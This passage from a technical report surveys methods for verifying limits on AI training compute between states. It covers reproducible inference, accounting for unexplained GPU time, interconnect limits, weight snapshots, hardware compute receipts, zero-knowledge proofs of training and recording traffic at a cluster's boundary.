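An honest rerun may not give exactly the same result. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how a language model can give different answers to the same prompt on the same kind of hardware with the same settings. The main reason is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits gets 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from left to right, because it rounds each sum down, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. A language model adds up billions of numbers, and a tiny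 difference can change which token it chooses next, after which the two answers may have little in common.

According to *DiFR* (2025), the order of addition often depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which changes with how busy it is. The order also varies between chips and software versions. Baker and colleagues list six sources of variation in inference and a remedy for each.

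| Source of variation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The program uses random numbers to choose tokens | Record the seeds that generate the random numbers |
| A mixture-of-experts model routes a token according to what else is in the batch | Rerun the whole batch |
| Chips add numbers in a different order | Use whole-number arithmetic, or fix the order |
| A sum exceeds the largest number that the format can hold | Handle the excess in a way that doesn't depend on the order |
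| The two sides round differently | Agree on one rounding rule |
| The hardware makes an error | Repeat the calculation |

Whole-number arithmetic removes most of the problem because it is exact, but the developer would have to convert its models. *LLM-42* instead generates tokens quickly, checks them with the same model before the user sees them, and goes back if the check finds a mismatch. The draft *A system overview* proposes that the developer record everything that affects rounding, such as the type of chip, the software version and the way the model is divided among chips. Of these factors, only the batch size changes while an inference service is running. With this record, a different type of machine could reproduce the original order of addition. The draft demonstrates this on a small model, Qwen3 4B, with software not yet optimised for speed.

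*DiFR* supports exact comparison when the model, software and hardware stay the same. When they vary, according to the paper, verifiers will probably need a statistical test that tolerates harmless differences. If the tolerance is too wide, a model that uses less compute could pass for the declared one, and the verifier would credit the developer with operations that never ran.

### Declared work that took longer than necessary

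A matching rerun doesn't show how efficiently the developer's own chips did the work. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips executed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. If the verifier accepts that explanation, it can't be sure that the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP weren't used for another computation.

Baker and colleagues propose three ways of dealing with this gap. The simplest is to count chip-hours and assume that the developer worked efficiently:

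chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × achievable utilisation).

On the example cluster, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of declared inference occupies 60,000 GPUs for 30 days at 40% utilisation. If the verifier thinks 50% was achievable, it accepts only 48,000 GPUs as accounted for. Adding the other 12,000 to the 15,000 that were already unexplained gives 27,000 unexplained GPUs. Although every rerun matched, those GPUs could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50% utilisation, more than twice the original remainder.

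An honest developer that really ran at 40% utilisation could not explain the 12,000 GPUs. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilisation on what similar clusters achieve in practice, and helping the developer reach it. Between rival states, that help would be technical assistance to a competitor.

The verifier could also estimate the operations that the chips executed and limit how far they may exceed the declared model FLOP. This suits inference, which normally involves no recomputation. For training, the verifier would have to either ban recomputation, which would make training substantially less efficient, or set the limit high enough to allow it. Full recomputation turns 6 × 10²⁵ model FLOP into 8 × 10²⁵ executed operations, so the limit would have to allow an excess of 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU threshold. The estimate also has to come from physical readings such as power, and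 the A100 study found that these readings are consistent with a very wide range of operation counts.

The third option is to check that chips show the physical readings expected of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors briefly see the code of an approved job while recording its power draw and network traffic. After that, inspectors would need only the readings, and would ask to see the code again if the readings changed. Nobody knows how stable such readings would be over time, or how reliable they would be if a state tried to imitate them.

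A developer might also pad its declared work with useless computation. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicate entries and unused calculations, and would require both intermediate and final results to match. They expect unused calculations to be the hardest to detect.

### Links too slow for training

Link limits avoid the problem of inefficient work because they don't depend on how much work the chips did. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the cables and switches in person and with cameras, without seeing any code.

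The proposal relies on the fact that training requires pods to exchange far more data than inference does. Scher and Thiergart calculate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B. In one common form of training, each pod holds a copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others after every step. The updates take up about 810 gigabytes and a step lasts 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. A pod that processes prompts reads about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

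Training methods designed for slow connections need less bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for inference but about 100 times too low for such training. Training a model of Llama's size would still need about 28 times the proposed limit even if pods could synchronise only once every 38 minutes, as INTELLECT-1 did, and compress their updates 100-fold.

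A developer could also place different layers of a model in different pods. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the limit would hold training done this way to 1,250 tokens per second even with 100-fold compression, compared with 2.6 million for Llama's actual training. A single pod could still train a model by itself, but at 40% utilisation it would perform only 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP a month and take more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

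Under the limit, loading a model of Llama's size into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow fast transfers at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. They leave open how to supervise these transfers. The limit might also prevent pods from generating images or video, and inspectors would have to rule out hidden connections such as radio. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in under two years.

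Slow links also don't stop a pod from generating training data, because a pod that writes text at the speed reported for Llama sends out about 17 kilobytes per second, well within the limit. Scher and Thiergart recognise that link limits would lose much of their value if generating data came to dominate the cost of training. Under the European Commission's rules, compute used to generate private synthetic data already counts as training compute. The 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP behind slow links in the example could therefore belong to a model's declared total, even though those chips never exchanged an update. Adding it to the unexplained 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the EU threshold.

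### Whether totals are enough

Harack and colleagues find that states could already verify some kinds of AI agreement, such as pooling resources for a shared project. They judge that rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort to build special verification hardware, install it in data centres, and set up a neutral data centre for the checks. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that states will use AI for secret military work that an agreement has to cover.

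*A system overview* expects that a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be sufficient evidence against a state that develops or deploys AI in secret. The draft considers rules that allow only approved models to run or that ban certain uses, such as fraud. Even an accurate total would show very little about whether a state was following these rules, so the author wants evidence that identifies every forward pass.

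The two positions are closer than they seem, because Harack and colleagues don't rely on totals alone. Their scheme also uses hashes and private checks of the underlying data, and one version adds recording devices on the data centre's network. The objection is strongest for rules about a model's properties or behaviour. For a limit on training compute, the verifier needs to know the total, and the difficulty is accounting for enough of the compute.

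Even then, a fixed limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. If training the same model takes a third as much compute next year, an unexplained 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could train a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The states could lower the limit to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer of the example cluster would then have to account for about 97% of each month's operations instead of 90%.

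*A system overview* points out that even sparse random checks can deter a state from cheating in secret, because the state would have to avoid detection every time. Deterrence works only if a failed check has consequences, but a state that is caught could blame a malfunction, since rounding differences and hardware faults also cause mismatches. The draft therefore calls for testing how often honestly declared work fails the checks, and for agreeing in advance on how to investigate a failure.

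Neither position is based on a trial in a working data centre. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested, and that states could probably get around the technical checks until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner.

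## Direct instrumentation: chip logs, compute receipts, proofs and network records

Most of the methods so far work from outside the training job, so they need subtraction, calibration or classification to estimate what the job did. Instrumentation would record the job's operations or data directly. Few of the designs exist as working hardware, but they could provide some information that a power meter can't.

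### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that later designs build on. It uses the model's weights, another word for its parameters. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights in its memory. The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software (firmware) pauses the chip, copies its piece of the weights to the developer's storage, and saves a hash of the copy where the developer can't change it.
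2. The developer keeps a training record of the kind used for re-execution and gives the verifier hashes of it.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the saved hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer uses re-execution on a computer that both sides trust to show that the matching record leads to those weights.

Each piece contains millions or billions of values, so another training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same one. A matching snapshot therefore links the chip to a particular run, and that run's record shows how much compute it used.

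For a developer with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would be enough to enforce a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, the inspections would have a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. The calculation assumes that the developer uses as few chips as possible for a whole year. At their peak rate, 314 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so only about 0.3% of the cluster would hold any evidence. The 90% figure applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because an early snapshot from a large run looks like one from a smaller, permitted run.

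Shavit also estimates the worldwide inspection effort. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, verifiers would need to do about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Sharing is still a problem because the same chips can run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to tell whether a chip is training a neural network. Until there is one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Inference is easier to handle, because the computer can check snapshots of a finished model's weights in a similar way.

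Shavit reports no measured overhead. Pausing one chip could hold up all the others working on the same job, and each checkpoint may take up terabytes. Checking the records is the hardest unsolved part, since researchers have found ways to fool early versions of these checks. Many chips already in use also lack the necessary security features.

### Receipts for each chip's operations

Snapshots show which run a chip worked on, but the verifier still has to get the number of operations from the training record. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes counting operations as they happen. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, which would attach a receipt to the chip's results. The verifier could trace these receipts back to the random weights at the start of training and add up the operations.

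Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how this could work on many chips:

1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory and a counter at zero.
2. The second processor keeps a log with a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced the data on its own chip.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the log goes with it.
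4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose GPUs A, B and C share a cluster. A and B train a model together while C answers users' queries. The table shows their logs in units of 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Moment | Log on A | Log on B | Log on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A: 0 | B: 0 | C: 0 |
| Halfway, after A and B exchange updates | A: 3, B: 2 | A: 3, B: 2 | C: 2 |
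| End, after the last exchange | A: 6, B: 4 | A: 6, B: 4 | C: 5 |

The receipt for the finished weights lists 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for A and 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for B, a total of 10²¹ FLOP. C sent nothing to A or B, so its work is not in their logs. A verifier who knew only the cluster's total of 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP would have to measure C's work and subtract it. With receipts, even a large error in the figure for C would not affect the total for the weights.

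The log needs a separate count for each chip to avoid counting work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total on A would count A's 2,000 operations twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000.

Receipts work less well when one chip switches between jobs. The log counts everything that could have influenced a result, so if A answered queries between training steps, those operations would be included in the model's total. If C generated training data for A, C's whole count up to that point would enter A's log, including its work for users. The total could then rise to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, although the European Commission would count only the part of C's work that generated the data. The log can also omit work that the Commission does count, such as generating samples that are later discarded, if the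 chip that does it never sends anything to the others.

The counters also include recomputation, so an honest developer's receipts could exceed its declared figure by up to a third. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways for the second processor to count operations, including the chip's own counters and its power draw. A count based on power would have the same errors as the power studies.

### Data that arrives without a receipt

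Training data normally comes from outside the cluster, where no processor has issued receipts. If the data contained the results of earlier training, the compute used to produce them would be missing from the total.

Petrie and Aarne would therefore give outside data its own entry in the log, with its size and a hash. In the example, the logs on A and B might also list 2 terabytes of text. An auditor could later inspect a sample of the data matching that hash and confirm that people wrote it. The system could let in small amounts of data without explanation, but would have to log them to keep the total from growing large.

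Another option is to accept only data that is several months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months if the chips stopped every run at 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data had to be at least three months old. This rule would slow the developer down, but the verifier still wouldn't know how much compute went into the data.

At 28 bytes per chip, the log for the 100,000-GPU cluster would take up about 3 megabytes. It can stay private, because the processors could add up the counts and sign a statement that the model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. To check a declared figure, a verifier would need a different statement, for example that the total is within 30% of the declaration. The processors could also confirm that a chip was idle, which would help account for all chip time.

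### The cost of counting with existing tools

Receipts require a low-overhead way to count operations. Software developers already use profilers, tools that read a chip's internal counters to find out why a program is slow. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a profiler to oversee models while protecting their privacy. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, reads the counters with NVIDIA's Nsight Compute and has run on three types of GPU, including the H100.

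According to Rahman and Tajdari, *Wave* identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy from 24 counters, but adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. With that overhead, a 30-day training run would take between 13 months and almost four and a half years.

The overhead is so high because Nsight Compute runs each small GPU program several times, reading different counters each time (*KEET*, 2026). *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026) also reports a high overhead for this tool, but a minimal one for NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, which records when each program runs and when data moves but doesn't provide the detailed counts.

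A counter that only added up arithmetic operations might therefore add much less overhead than a full profiler. A verifier could also profile a sample of training steps. Profiling one step in 10,000 would add about 0.5% to the running time, even at the higher overhead. The verifier would have to choose the steps at random and have some reason to believe the others were similar.

### Tamper-resistant chips

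Receipts are not reliable evidence if the developer can open the hardware and change the counts. For checking past work, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for the enclosure to show signs of tampering, as long as inspectors visit. To enforce a limit on future training, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip when someone breaks in.

Similar enclosures already protect small processors that handle secret keys. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard, and nobody has publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably get into the best enclosures available today. An enclosure for an AI chip must also let out far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200.

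They have no measured cost for a complete system. As a rough guide, they consider it acceptable to add 1% to 2% to the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, or 5% if regulations require it. They also estimate that encrypting all traffic over an H100's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology to be ready by 2027. But they estimated that chips with built-in protection would replace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chip maker started work. The second processor could be added to existing machines sooner, perhaps as part of the network card, but it would be easier to bypass.

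NVIDIA's confidential computing already provides some protection by using keys inside the hardware to sign a record of the software that a machine loads. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that it covered only single machines and that NVIDIA did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were using such features to build records of how developers trained their models. These records might be good enough for a domestic regulator, but probably not for a treaty between rival states.

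### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that it trained a model as declared while keeping the weights, data and design secret. Until recently, this looked prohibitively expensive. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that the proof would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training.

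Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that a developer could avoid most of this overhead by proving only randomly selected parts of a run. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of the model's design, its starting weights and its data. During training, the GPUs would hash some of their intermediate results at every step. A separate device would hash the traffic between servers, so that the developer couldn't invent a consistent record of training that never happened.

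The verifier could then ask about any step. The developer would rerun it from stored weights and use the intermediate results to generate a proof that these results match the published hashes and that a random sample of the calculations is correct. The design determines how many operations each step requires, so the number of steps would give the run's model FLOP. Recomputation would therefore not distort the comparison with the declared figure. But the proof would cover only the declared run, not the cluster's other work.

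Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that these changes would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order so that a rerun gives exactly the same result. They base that part of the projection on measurements of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, where the running time increased by 1.6% to 8.2%. The projection leaves out the cost of generating the proofs. It also assumes that GPUs don't split the calculations within a layer, because existing ways of making that repeatable reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%.

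They also project that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They have not yet measured the complete system's performance, so the cost and timeline are only projections.

The paper lists 13 open problems. The central engineering problem is matching the values inside the GPUs to the data packets on the network. The list also includes supporting mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, and the design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues started with the initial training of dense models because it is the simplest case, and they expect to add the others without redesigning the system. Until then, the method would not cover much of the training behind current frontier models.

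### Recording traffic at the cluster's boundary

A verifier could record only what enters and leaves the cluster, without changing the chips or the training job. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on every link to the outside world. The device would overwrite the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, even out the timing and hash the contents.

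The verifier would receive only the hashes, while the developer kept the contents. The verifier could later pick a hash and ask the developer to explain it, and the developer would send the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility for re-execution. Passive optical splitters would let each side check the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it, so the recording device wouldn't need a processor that both sides trust.

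Boundary recording is intended to detect the results of undeclared work when they leave the cluster. It doesn't prevent the work or count operations. If the weights of a declared model leave the cluster, the hashes don't show whether training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or 4 × 10²⁵. The verifier would still need the training record to determine that.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes measuring how much information could leave the cluster unnoticed. The verifier would select an output at random and check how well a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output could contain. The paper proposes three ways to run the check privately, one using zero-knowledge proofs, and outlines a plan for a prototype.

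Even a small amount of unexplained information per token can matter on a large cluster. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that current methods of rerunning inference leave about 0.1 bits per token unexplained. If each of the example cluster's 100,000 GPUs generated 2,000 tokens per second, that would total 20 megabits per second. At that rate, the developer could send out a model with 400 billion 16-bit parameters (800 gigabytes) in less than four days. This is a worst case in which the whole cluster serves users and the developer controls every answer. Exactly repeatable inference would remove most of the problem.

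Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing data from a cluster of this size would fill at most 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

The device is still a concept, although most of its parts are already on the market. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, but they estimate that a full cluster could send out 40 gigabytes per second. Existing network hardware is much faster than their simulation, and they expect that a small team could build a demonstration in only a few months. The method also requires physical monitoring of the site to rule out any other connection.

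According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic as part of its ASL-3 security measures, which help protect model weights from theft. A limit that the developer operates itself gives an outside verifier little evidence, but it does show that a developer can control traffic at the boundary and still run an AI service.

Boundary recording falls between instrumentation and outside observation. It captures the data itself, as instrumentation does, and the verifier can later check what that data was. But the recording happens outside the chips and the job, as with a power meter, and doesn't capture the calculations inside the cluster.

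### Comparing the methods

The costs in the table are not directly comparable, because only the profiling figure describes the measured cost of a working system.

| Method | Readiness | What the verifier has to trust | Secrets exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Design only, with no secure way yet to check training records | Firmware, chip inspections and a shared computer | Hashes go to the verifier; weights, data and settings go to the shared computer | Not measured; includes pauses, storage and partial reruns |
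| Compute receipts | Design only; 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in hardware, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate | The second processor, its enclosure and audits of outside data | Possibly only that the total is below a limit, though auditors may see some training data | Target of 1% to 2% of data-centre cost |
| Detailed profiling | Available now | The profiler and the machine it runs on | Counter readings, which can reveal the type of workload | 1,200% to 5,300% more running time |
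| Zero-knowledge proofs | Blueprint; about 36 months to a proof of concept, by its authors' projection | The cryptography and the device that records network traffic | Very little beyond the statement proved | 2% to 10% of training cost (projected), plus the cost of generating proofs |
| Boundary recording | Concept, with most parts available | Monitoring of the site and the facility that reruns the work | Hashes go to the verifier; prompts and answers go to the facility | Storage below 1% of data-centre cost (estimated), plus equipment and reruns |
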